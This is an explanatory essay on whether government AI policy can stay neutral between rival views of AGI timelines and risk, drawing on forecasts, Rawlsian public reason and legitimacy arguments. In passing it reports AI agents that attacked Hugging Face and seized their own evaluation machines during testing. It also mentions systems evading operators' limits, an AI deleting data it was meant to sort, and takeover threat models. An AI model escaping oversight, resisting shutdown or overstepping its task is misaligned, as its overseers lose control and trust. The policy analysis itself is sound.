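# Should government AI policy stay neutral between rival views of AGI timelines and risks?

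## What do experts disagree about, and what could government neutrality mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how dangerous it would be and when it will arrive, with serious estimates ranging from the next year or two into the next century. Governments have to make AI policy in the meantime. Some argue that they should stay neutral by not basing policy on any one camp's forecast. Critics reply that no government can be neutral, because every policy, including doing nothing, works well under some forecasts and badly under others.

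In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or a similar threshold. It is most useful as a probability distribution over years, since a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. The usual explanation of how this might happen is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

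AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One group of researchers compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, using adapted psychological tests, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Others mean a system that could automate nearly all AI research.

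Forecasters also differ over which stage of AI development they are dating. A capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it, then spreads into products and workplaces, and later changes the economy or the balance of military power. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to use. In wargames in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

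The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers below can see that they will walk into it and can plan for poor visibility, but they can't say exactly which step will take them inside. He thinks AI has already reached this unclear boundary. A recent article in *Nature* argued that existing frontier systems count as AGI.

### Three views of where AI is going

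The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts the policy debate into three loose camps: "mirage", "normal technology" and "autonomous power". Many people hold parts of more than one view. The Federation sees a deeper disagreement underlying the one about AI's capabilities, over who the actors are: people alone, people and institutions working with AI, or eventually the AI systems themselves.

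People in the mirage camp regard AI as oversold. They expect today's limitations to persist, and they attribute much of its apparent generality to flattering benchmarks, selective demonstrations and people's tendency to assume that fluent text comes from a mind. As precedents, they cite cryptocurrency and the earlier "AI winters", when funding collapsed after grand claims failed. They fear fraud, wasted capital, public bodies buying systems that don't work, and ministers being distracted by science-fiction risks. They think government should police false claims, buy carefully and guard against a financial bubble.

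Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the second camp its name in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, since their examples of normal technology include electricity and the internet. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that they are "not AI skeptics". They argue that AI's effects will take time because new methods have to become products, and then firms have to reorganise around them. Electric power barely showed in productivity figures for almost forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades in the same way, with people in charge throughout, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence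 incoherent.

This camp therefore fears familiar problems: inequality, brittle systems in hospitals or armies, staff who trust a machine too much, and low-skilled attackers who gain new powers. Narayanan and Kapoor ask government to reduce uncertainty and invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. They oppose most nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

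The autonomous power camp rejects the comparison with electricity because electricity does not pursue goals. Its members believe that current systems may lead within years to AI well beyond human ability, and that such systems could be hard to control even if well-intentioned people build them. They point to the pace of AI progress in software engineering. If AI does most AI research, each generation would help build the next one faster, which is known as recursive self-improvement. They also argue from first principles that a system with almost any ambitious goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They hope for enormous gains in science and medicine, and they fear loss of control, extreme concentration of power and, at worst, extinction. They want government to pursue control of frontier systems, oversight of the computing power that trains them, and secure data centres.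 Paul Christiano, who co-invented the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, goes further in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He calls for shared safety standards and international coordination, and thinks developers should probably slow down now.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the position into imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world, and notes that each combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A person can therefore think AI is heading that way and still doubt that it will get there by 2030.

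The events of 2026 affect the three views unequally. On a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, AI systems produced acceptable work less than 2% of the time a year ago and now do so about 40% of the time, according to figures from Christiano in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than in the whole previous decade. The mirage camp's prediction that current limits will persist is hard to reconcile with either claim. Its worries about fraud and bubbles still stand, because a capable technology can attract too much money. This sort of evidence does much less to challenge the normal technology view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to come from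 slow adoption and say their argument holds however fast the underlying methods improve.

### What the current forecasts measure

Four sets of figures illustrate the current range of views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) collects answers that a standing panel gave in April and May. Superforecasters are people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions. Ord published his own probability distribution alongside that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Christiano's numbers give the chance of a disaster, while the others estimate when AI will reach a given capability.

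| Forecaster | What has to happen | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Experts: median 2050, 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065. Superforecasters: median 2047. All assume that AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
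| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to some year after 2050 |
| Christiano, in Infobae | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three (September 2026) |

No two rows concern the same event. The panel's bar includes a price: the AI may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour, so a brilliant but ruinously expensive system would not count. Panellists were also dating the year in which more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and agreement may come later than the thing itself. Their medians are conditional as well. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If half of that chance falls by 2050, the overall probability by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the same sum for 2039 gives about 20%. (This is rough,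 because the medians for the two questions need not come from the same people.)

Ord defines his threshold by its consequences because he wants to know how long a plan has to produce results before the world changes. Kokotajlo's date depends heavily on the milestone. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from his group, the AI Futures Project, put his median at mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

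The forecasts are closer together than the dates 2030, 2038 and 2050 suggest, because each forecast spreads its probability over many years. Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon, gives at least a 10% chance that his threshold won't be reached by 2050. Even the panel's experts, who sound relaxed by comparison, put about a fifth of their probability before 2040. Ord suggests that a politician who understood such a distribution would sum it up as "no idea", because AGI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now.

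The shortest dates rest on an assumption that matters for policy. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stated explicitly that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. The dates are therefore not fixed, because a government that responded to them by slowing development would change the outcome being forecast.

Christiano opened his first lecture in November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as helpless as a private person trying to stop the US military. He said he has no quantitative model of this risk and that any number is a subjective opinion. He would put the chance at around 50% if the industry built AI as quickly and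 easily as it could, but he hopes it is much lower because he does not expect the industry to move that fast. The 15% he gave in September is consistent with "high risk", since 15% is a very large chance of losing the planet, but he did not mean that a takeover is probable. He may also have become more worried since September. He said his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress had risen in two months from a half to about two thirds.

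### Dates, danger, remedies and values

Experts disagree about both when AGI will arrive and how harmful it will be, and their views do not fit on a single scale from "soon and terrible" to "late and harmless".

The journalist Derek Thompson is a counterexample. He accepts the normal technology account of the economy, in which AI affects jobs slowly, but thinks the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. These views are consistent because, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Dangerous abilities could also appear in systems that fall well short of AGI on any definition. Conversely, many people expect AGI soon and look forward to it. Ord notes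 that the industry's boosters talk about short timelines as much as people who worry about AI do.

People who agree about the danger may still disagree about what a given policy would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear nonproliferation was workable, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think rivals can match the leading systems within months, so restrictions would bring a short delay and then fail. Someone could share all of Christiano's fears and still accept that argument against licences. But the value of a few months' delay depends on what one expects to happen in that time, so judgments about policy still depend partly on AI timelines.

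Experts also disagree about values. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restricting companies whose tools others might misuse needs a stronger justification than restricting the people who do the harm. Better forecasting would not settle that question, because it is about liberty and responsibility.

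A government that wants to be neutral might decline to guess when AGI will arrive and still take a side on whether licences work, or on how much freedom to give up for safety.

### Four meanings of neutrality

In the least demanding sense, neutrality means that ministers and official strategies endorse no forecast of when AGI will come or how dangerous it will be. This is easy to do but does little to make policy neutral, since a ministry can still plan power stations or draft licences based on an unstated guess about dates.

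In a second sense, a policy is neutral if the case for it does not depend on a claim that one informed camp rejects. This is neutrality of reasons. A rule that hospitals must be able to keep working through a cyberattack meets this standard, because people can see the point of it without a theory of AI. The standard would rule out capping the size of AI models on the ground that superintelligence is near, since one camp rejects that claim.

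A policy has neutrality of effect if its results do not favour the future that one camp expects or wants. The hospital rule comes fairly close. A large subsidy for data centres does not have it, whatever reason the government gives, because it speeds up AI development, whose pace is in dispute.

Last, neutrality can be procedural, meaning that the government takes advice from all camps and spreads its research money among them. Even this is hard. The Federation of American Scientists set out to map all three views fairly, yet it analyses global risk largely through the normal technology and autonomous power views and leaves the mirage view mostly aside. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also helped fund the project. That does not make the analysis wrong, but an official who relied on it alone would learn less about the mirage view than about the other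 two.

A duty to report incidents shows how a policy can be neutral in one of these senses but not another. Suppose a legislature requires AI developers to tell a public agency whenever one of their systems causes serious harm or gets past the limits its operators set for it. The law doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive, so the government endorses none of the rival views. The reasons for the law can also be neutral, because people can support it whichever view they hold. Those who think AI's abilities are illusory will want a public record of products that fail, and those who fear loss of control will want early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency and auditing among the measures on which they and their opponents agree. The legislature can justify the law by saying that a government cannot deal with failures it never hears about, which no camp denies. But if the preamble cited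 the approach of superintelligence, the law would no longer be neutral in its reasons, even though developers would have to do exactly the same things.

The effects are less even, because any incident-reporting law must define an incident. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the platform Hugging Face and took over the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. A law that covers only deaths, injuries or large financial losses might not apply to it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses this case to argue that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, and that the European reporting duty also has important limits.

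If the legislature chooses the narrow definition, the agency's files will fill with ordinary accidents, and AI will look like other technology. If the definition also includes escapes that hurt nobody, the agency will build up a record that makes licences and slowdowns easier to pass. Under either definition, the paperwork will burden small firms more than large ones, which pushes the industry slightly towards the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against. The law would also fail the procedural test if its drafters consulted only safety researchers or only the companies, however acceptable its reasons were.

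### The two theses

The case for neutrality is that informed people look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about AGI, and nobody has a way to settle the matter soon. A government that restricts what people may build, sell or publish owes them reasons they could accept, and a forecast that much of the field rejects is not such a reason. Forecasts also change, and measures designed for one future can do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic action against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because it would concentrate the industry in a few firms and leave society relying on a single line of defence. On this view, government should do the many useful things that every camp can support, and go further only when evidence has convinced the doubters.

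The opposing case is that government cannot stay outside the dispute. Policymakers "cannot avoid making assumptions" about AI's course, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and can only choose whether to make them openly. A government that waits, for example, is assuming that there is time. Ord compares officials who pick the comfortable forecast to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it will not. He argues that waiting for proof would not help, since the uncertainty will probably last until events are upon us, when only the crudest responses remain. On this view, if informed people see a real chance of an irreversible disaster, a government that does only what sceptics accept is letting them set its policy.

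These arguments conflict less directly than they seem to, because the first is mostly about reasons and the second mostly about effects. They could both be sound, since it may be that no AI law has neutral effects but many rest on reasons that all camps share. The two sides would still disagree about whether such laws would be enough if the autonomous power camp turned out to be right and, if not, whether a government may go further based on a forecast that many of its citizens have good grounds to doubt.

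## Is it legitimate to restrict people on the strength of a contested forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments cannot legitimately restrict what people do on the strength of a contested forecast. They first argued this in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore them, but an official who acts on a forecast imposes it on everyone and so must be able to explain it to the public. They don't object to companies using the same forecasts for their own decisions.

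Their argument runs as follows:

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and it acts illegitimately without one.
2. "Controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject" do not supply such a justification.
3. The belief that AI may escape human control is controversial in this way.
4. Some policies, such as requiring a licence to develop certain AI models, limit freedom and depend on that belief.

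It follows that governments should not adopt those policies while the dispute lasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to last. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that the camps differ in worldview and in how they handle evidence, and that research is unlikely to bring them together. (They also hold that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is a separate claim.)

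Governments have a stronger duty to explain a policy when its burdens fall unevenly. One example is a limit on open models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. Officials who imposed one would be asking the people who benefit from these models to give them up because of a danger that many of those people do not believe in.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should adopt value pluralism, which means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept and trying to avoid restrictions on freedom that some of those people could reasonably reject. They also say a policy should be robust, meaning that it should still help, or at least do no harm, if its key assumptions turn out to be wrong. They cite SB 1047, the Californian bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as evidence that justification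 matters in practice. Some of its opponents were companies protecting their own interests. But in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars and advocates of progress who also opposed it thought the state was exceeding its authority, because the case for the bill persuaded only people who already shared its premises. This is useful evidence of why people objected, but they may have been sincere and still mistaken about whether the state was overstepping.

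### Rawls on public reason and science

The principle belongs to the tradition of public reason, whose most influential exponent was the American philosopher John Rawls. Its central idea is that officials should justify laws with reasons that everyone bound by them could accept, even though citizens disagree about religion and morality. Rawls thought that free societies produce lasting disagreement even among intelligent people of good will. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he called the causes of this disagreement the burdens of judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, they include complex and conflicting scientific evidence, vague concepts, differences in how people weigh the same considerations, and the influence of life experience on how people read evidence. The dispute about AGI has all of these features, so people on either side need not be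 foolish or dishonest.

Rawls also said that when officials argue about fundamental questions, they may base their factual claims only on widely accepted common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". He ruled out elaborate economic theories if they are in dispute. A forecast of superintelligence by 2030 fails this test, and so does the forecast that AI will change society slowly, over decades. A national parliament therefore could not cite the slow forecast as its reason for forbidding provinces to regulate AI.

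In other respects Rawls asked for less than Narayanan and Kapoor do. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) applies his standard to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as voting rights and the basic liberties, and not to every statute. Officials must sincerely believe that other citizens might reasonably accept their reasons, but Rawls did not expect everyone to agree. When reasonable people reach a stand-off they vote, and the result is legitimate law even for those who think it wrong. In his example, Catholics who lose a vote on abortion can keep arguing against the right to it while recognising that the law is legitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's wording seems to give any reasonable objector a veto, which Rawls's standard does not.

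On Rawls's account, a vote settles the matter only if citizens argued and voted on public reasons, so it matters whether a disputed forecast can be a public reason. Rawls left this unclear because, as Jønch-Clausen and Kappel complain in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016), he never explained when science counts as uncontroversial.

Badano and Bonotti argue in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (2020) that his wording is too strict. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but they disagree sharply about what legislators need to know: how fast it will happen and what countermeasures would achieve in each region. If only undisputed conclusions counted, legislators could use very little science. Badano and Bonotti would admit a disputed conclusion as long as citizens share the standards its supporters used to reach it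 and can find no gross error in how they applied them. They take these standards from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who listed five for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness.

They also require people to agree that the standards apply to the subject in question. Many agnostics accept the logical analysis of concepts in general but deny that it can establish anything about God, so proofs of God's existence are not public reasons on this account. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position on AI. They accept statistical forecasting for car accidents and think forecasters' track records have been invaluable in geopolitics, but they deny that such methods can show how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

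Much of the evidence that worries the autonomous power camp is more ordinary, however. Researchers can measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, or how often it evades its operators' limits, and hardly anyone denies that scientific standards apply to such experiments. On Badano and Bonotti's account, a legislator could offer these results as a public reason even though experts draw different conclusions from them. It is much harder to offer a bare subjective estimate, such as Christiano's 15% chance of catastrophe, as a public reason.

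### Disagreement about facts, and who counts as reasonable

Most philosophers of public reason had religion and morality in mind, and some doubt that its restrictions should cover facts at all. Harry Brighouse argues that people change something about who they are when they revise their moral beliefs, but not when they revise their empirical ones. Andrew Lister thinks that a law based on a disputed economic theory does not raise the same moral concern as a law based on one religion's idea of salvation. If they are right, the argument against licences fails, because a forecast about AI is an empirical claim.

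Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, reports both views and rejects them. He points out that if officials could use whatever facts they liked, a president could call climate change a hoax and refuse to act on it, and a defender of public reason would have no grounds to object. He also argues that factual beliefs are often tied to people's worldviews, and that a disputed fact can decide whether the state coerces someone, just as a disputed value can.

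Beliefs about AI fit this description fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a follow-up study to one large forecasting tournament traced many of the disagreements about AI risk to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. It would be wrong for officials to treat such a dispute as a technical detail that an expert can settle.

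But a state cannot be neutral about facts in general, because governments can do very little without taking some things to be true and others false. The Danish article *Statslig neutralitet* ("State neutrality") discusses a creationist argument for this kind of neutrality, which holds that schools should treat rival accounts of the facts as evenhandedly as rival religions. More modestly, Bellolio thinks officials owe citizens a justification for the facts behind coercive laws, including citizens who reject those facts, but he does not think officials have to give way to every objector.

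This seems the better standard for AGI, because people who expect an AI takeover and people who think the idea is nonsense will all face the same outcome. The state can let a Catholic and an atheist each live by their own beliefs by leaving both alone, but it cannot let each side of the AGI dispute have the future it believes in. Toleration, which works reasonably well for religion, therefore does not solve this problem.

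Legitimacy also depends on whose objections count. Rawls's reasonable people offer one another fair terms of cooperation, keep to them even when doing so goes against their own interests, and accept the burdens of judgment. A company's objection to a licence does not count if its only reason is that it would lose money, but a scholar's objection that the licence would concentrate power in a few firms does.

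Some philosophers add that reasonable people must accept overwhelming evidence. Catriona McKinnon, for example, holds that denying human-caused warming falls outside the limits of reasonable disagreement. No forecast about AGI is nearly as well established as human-caused warming, so this stricter test excludes neither the normal technology camp nor the autonomous power camp. It does exclude some specific claims, and it will exclude more as evidence accumulates. A few years ago, people could reasonably doubt that AI agents would attack a real company's systems during a test. They no longer can after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although they can still reasonably doubt that it foreshadows a takeover. Legislators therefore have a stronger justification for restrictions when they cite the attack than when they cite a possible takeover.

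### Would existing regulation survive?

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that the principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge amount of existing law and prevent most new regulation. Governments have long acted on risks they could only estimate, including those of climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Tokson imagines a regulator whose scientists report that a new technology could cause enormous harm to civilians, though they can't say precisely how likely this is. He thinks only the most radical libertarian would have the regulator wait for precise figures. He accepts that a particular rule may still be a bad idea, for instance if it would sacrifice benefits that outweigh the harm, and claims only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation in advance.

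This is a strong objection to the principle as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it in 2024, because almost every safety law has sincere and well-informed opponents. A defender might reply that regulators in Tokson's examples had past cases and tested models to work from, and Tokson himself grants that the uncertainty about AI is greater. But then restrictions would be illegitimate because AI forecasts lack a sound method, not merely because reasonable people reject them. The argument from legitimacy becomes an argument about the quality of forecasts, and it would weaken as the forecasts improved.

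Narayanan and Kapoor have since put the point more moderately. In 2025 they wrote that certain kinds of restrictions violate the principle and that it is unclear how to quantify the downside. This suggests that they see a violation as a serious drawback but perhaps not an absolute bar. By 2026 they said outright that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification than other policies do.

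### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan set out this later position in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say three features make an intervention more extraordinary. It may be precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials anticipate rather than harm that has occurred, and this is especially extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative would work. It may limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools others might misuse. And it may bypass the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders, so that restrictions on liberty escape democratic control. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They put voluntary testing of models before release low on this scale and describe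 export controls on chips as modest.

They illustrate the dangers with two episodes from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about how to make bombs. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who had knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. Around the same time, the federal government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their communications. It imposed export controls, proposed that companies build in a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and the executive branch later rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

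The encryption case is a good warning about how easily officials overlook the benefits of a technology they see mainly as a threat. The bomb bill is weaker evidence, because legislators corrected the worst of it before it became law, as the normal process is meant to allow. The history is also mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

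They also worry that restrictions on AI would lead to others. Governments built the nuclear nonproliferation regime once, but AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, and similar controls on each new one would permanently expand the state's power over what people build, publish and research. They therefore ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would forbid open models, require approval for every release, or prevent researchers from moving abroad. This is a fair question, and supporters could answer it by writing limits and an expiry date into the law.

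The three features describe restrictions aimed at the misuse of AI better than restrictions aimed at loss of control. Suppose a legislature, after the usual hearings, requires companies to obtain a licence before training very large AI systems, in case one escapes. The law is precautionary, but it has gone through the normal process, and it restricts the companies that would be responsible for an escape because they built the system. It would also affect customers who lose access to a useful product, as happens when a regulator delays a drug. So by Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, a licensing law aimed at loss of control may be less extraordinary than an executive order that keeps a chatbot from the public because criminals might use it.

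### Spending, disclosure duties and bans

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their principle to policies that restrict freedom, not to measures such as more funding for defences against AI risks. One influential account of public reason supports this distinction. Charles Larmore argues that coercing people for reasons they could not reasonably accept fails to respect them, which implies that coercion in particular needs a special justification. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics find it odd that, on this view, a government would not have to give public reasons for how it spends state lottery proceeds.

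A test that looks only at coercion gives the same odd result for AI policy. A government that funds research into controlling AI forbids nobody anything. It spends taxpayers' money, but they would owe the tax anyway, and sceptics can tolerate a research grant they consider pointless, as they tolerate many others. A large subsidy for data centres would also pass the test because it would force nobody to do anything, yet by bringing AGI forward it could affect people's lives far more than a modest licensing rule.

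Disclosure duties, such as incident reporting, are coercive, but they leave developers free to build and sell what they like. Officials can also justify them without relying on a forecast.

A ban on publishing research or a model's code restricts expression, one of the basic liberties that Rawls wanted to protect most strictly. A cap on data centre size looks more like planning law, which he would have left to ordinary majorities. Critics doubt that anyone can draw this line cleanly, since almost everything a government does affects somebody's liberties or resources. Even so, the distinction gives a legislature a reason to regulate hardware before it regulates what people may publish.

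### The risk to everyone else

The discussion so far has covered only how to justify a policy to the people it restricts, but people it puts at risk may also be owed a justification. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue, cautiously and for now, measures such as encouraging the open release of models, while granting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Nobody would lose any freedom, but people who fear such an AI would face more of the danger because the government had acted on a forecast they reject. They seem to deserve an explanation as much as a developer who needs a licence.

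The argument from imposed risk starts from the premise that anyone who does something that could kill strangers owes them a justification, and that a person's freedom does not ordinarily include endangering others without their agreement. A state that permits the activity is also involved, because its courts and police stop others from shutting down the developer's laboratory. If sceptics may reasonably reject a restriction because it rests on the alarming forecast, worried citizens have the same grounds for rejecting exposure to a risk that is allowed because of the reassuring one.

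Sceptics can fairly answer that calling AI development an imposed risk assumes what is in dispute. Nobody can rule out an alien invasion, as Narayanan and Kapoor remark, and governments sensibly do little about it. People who claim that developers are endangering them need positive evidence of a kind that sceptics would recognise, such as experiments in which AI systems resist correction. They do not have to prove that a disaster is likely, just as the neighbours of a fireworks factory do not have to prove that it will explode.

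The argument may also rule out too much, as Narayanan and Kapoor's principle does. Cars and aircraft expose people to risks they never agreed to, and if anyone could refuse every such risk, society would build almost nothing. If developers could veto restrictions and worried citizens could veto exposure to risk, no AI policy would be legitimate, including having no policy. The sensible conclusion is that neither group has a veto and that they need a fair way to decide together.

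In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that democracies should decide whether to permit the pursuit of AGI at all before they discuss safety rules. They say that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, and that a few people in a handful of companies are now making the choice for everyone. They consider this undemocratic even if the companies mean well, because a board of directors cannot represent whole societies and a company that invites public input still decides which questions to ask. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can choose to slow or stop a technology. If the public did decide in favour of AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want close democratic oversight and a well-funded public programme alongside the private ones.

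This demand does not rest on anyone's timeline, since the companies say that they are trying to build AGI. Lazar and Pascal also argue that even a safe and obedient AGI could end democracy, and that argument does rely on a forecast. If a system governed better than people, they argue, people would be tempted to let it take over administrative tasks, then choose the tasks, and eventually set society's priorities. From experience with automation, they expect that human supervisors would fail to use the controls they had. Narayanan and Kapoor expect almost the opposite, that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. A legislature that banned AGI to save democracy would therefore be restricting people on the strength of a contested prediction.

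A ban on AGI would also be hard to define. Cloning a person is a distinct act, whereas developers pursue AGI largely by improving the general-purpose models that people already use. Lazar and Pascal define AGI as a system that matches the median human at every cognitive task, a lower bar than many others set. To enforce a ban, officials would have to limit something they can measure, such as computing power, which would also affect people who only want better medical software.

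A democracy can still decide. Rawls thought a stand-off should be settled by a vote among people who have given one another reasons they can recognise as reasons, with the losers free to keep arguing afterwards. A legislature that examined the evidence in public could legitimately either require licences for advanced AI or refuse to. Leaving the choice to the companies because legislators did not want to take sides would be harder to defend.

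## Are forecasts about AGI reliable enough to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody can forecast an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, deduction or appeal to personal judgment, and that only personal judgment is available for human extinction caused by AI.

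An inductive estimate starts from similar past events. A car insurer looks at accidents among drivers in the same city. Using a different comparison group might change the estimate by about 20%, which is a small enough difference for setting premiums. Political events are harder to estimate, though a Greek exit from the euro would at least have resembled other failed negotiations. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

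A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the world works. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but estimates of the brain's computation span orders of magnitude, and this method can't predict whether people could control AGI.

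That leaves subjective estimates, which vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either group's estimates.

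A good track record can sometimes support a forecast that comes without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that it is poor evidence for tiny probabilities. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. The argument is much weaker for large probabilities. If someone gives a 15% chance to events that almost never happen, a few dozen questions will reveal the error, provided those questions resemble the one at issue.

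Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so it is safer to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor know of reasons why forecasters might err downwards, but they set them aside because they think the people who want restrictions should carry the burden of proof. Assigning the burden of proof does not show that the risk is low. One reader also pointed out in the comments that the essay itself confidently forecasts that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk.

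### Splitting the risk into steps

Tokson replies that human extinction from AI looks unprecedented only if one treats it as a single event. He divides it into three steps. First, someone builds AI that is generally more capable than people. Second, its makers fail to align it with human interests. Third, the AI wipes out the species it has displaced. For the first step, forecasters can look at the games and tests on which AI already beats people, and at earlier breakthroughs in AI design. For the second, they can look at cases where AI misbehaved, such as a system that had to sort data quickly and deleted it all, and at the long history of employees and companies that did not serve the people they worked for. For the third, they can look at the species that humans have driven to extinction, at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. Tokson says forecasters then only have to multiply the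 three probabilities.

Misaligned AI is a better precedent than extinct animals because researchers can run experiments on it and now have far more examples than Tokson had in 2024. The analogy with extinct animals is also much looser, since no animal designed its own competitor.

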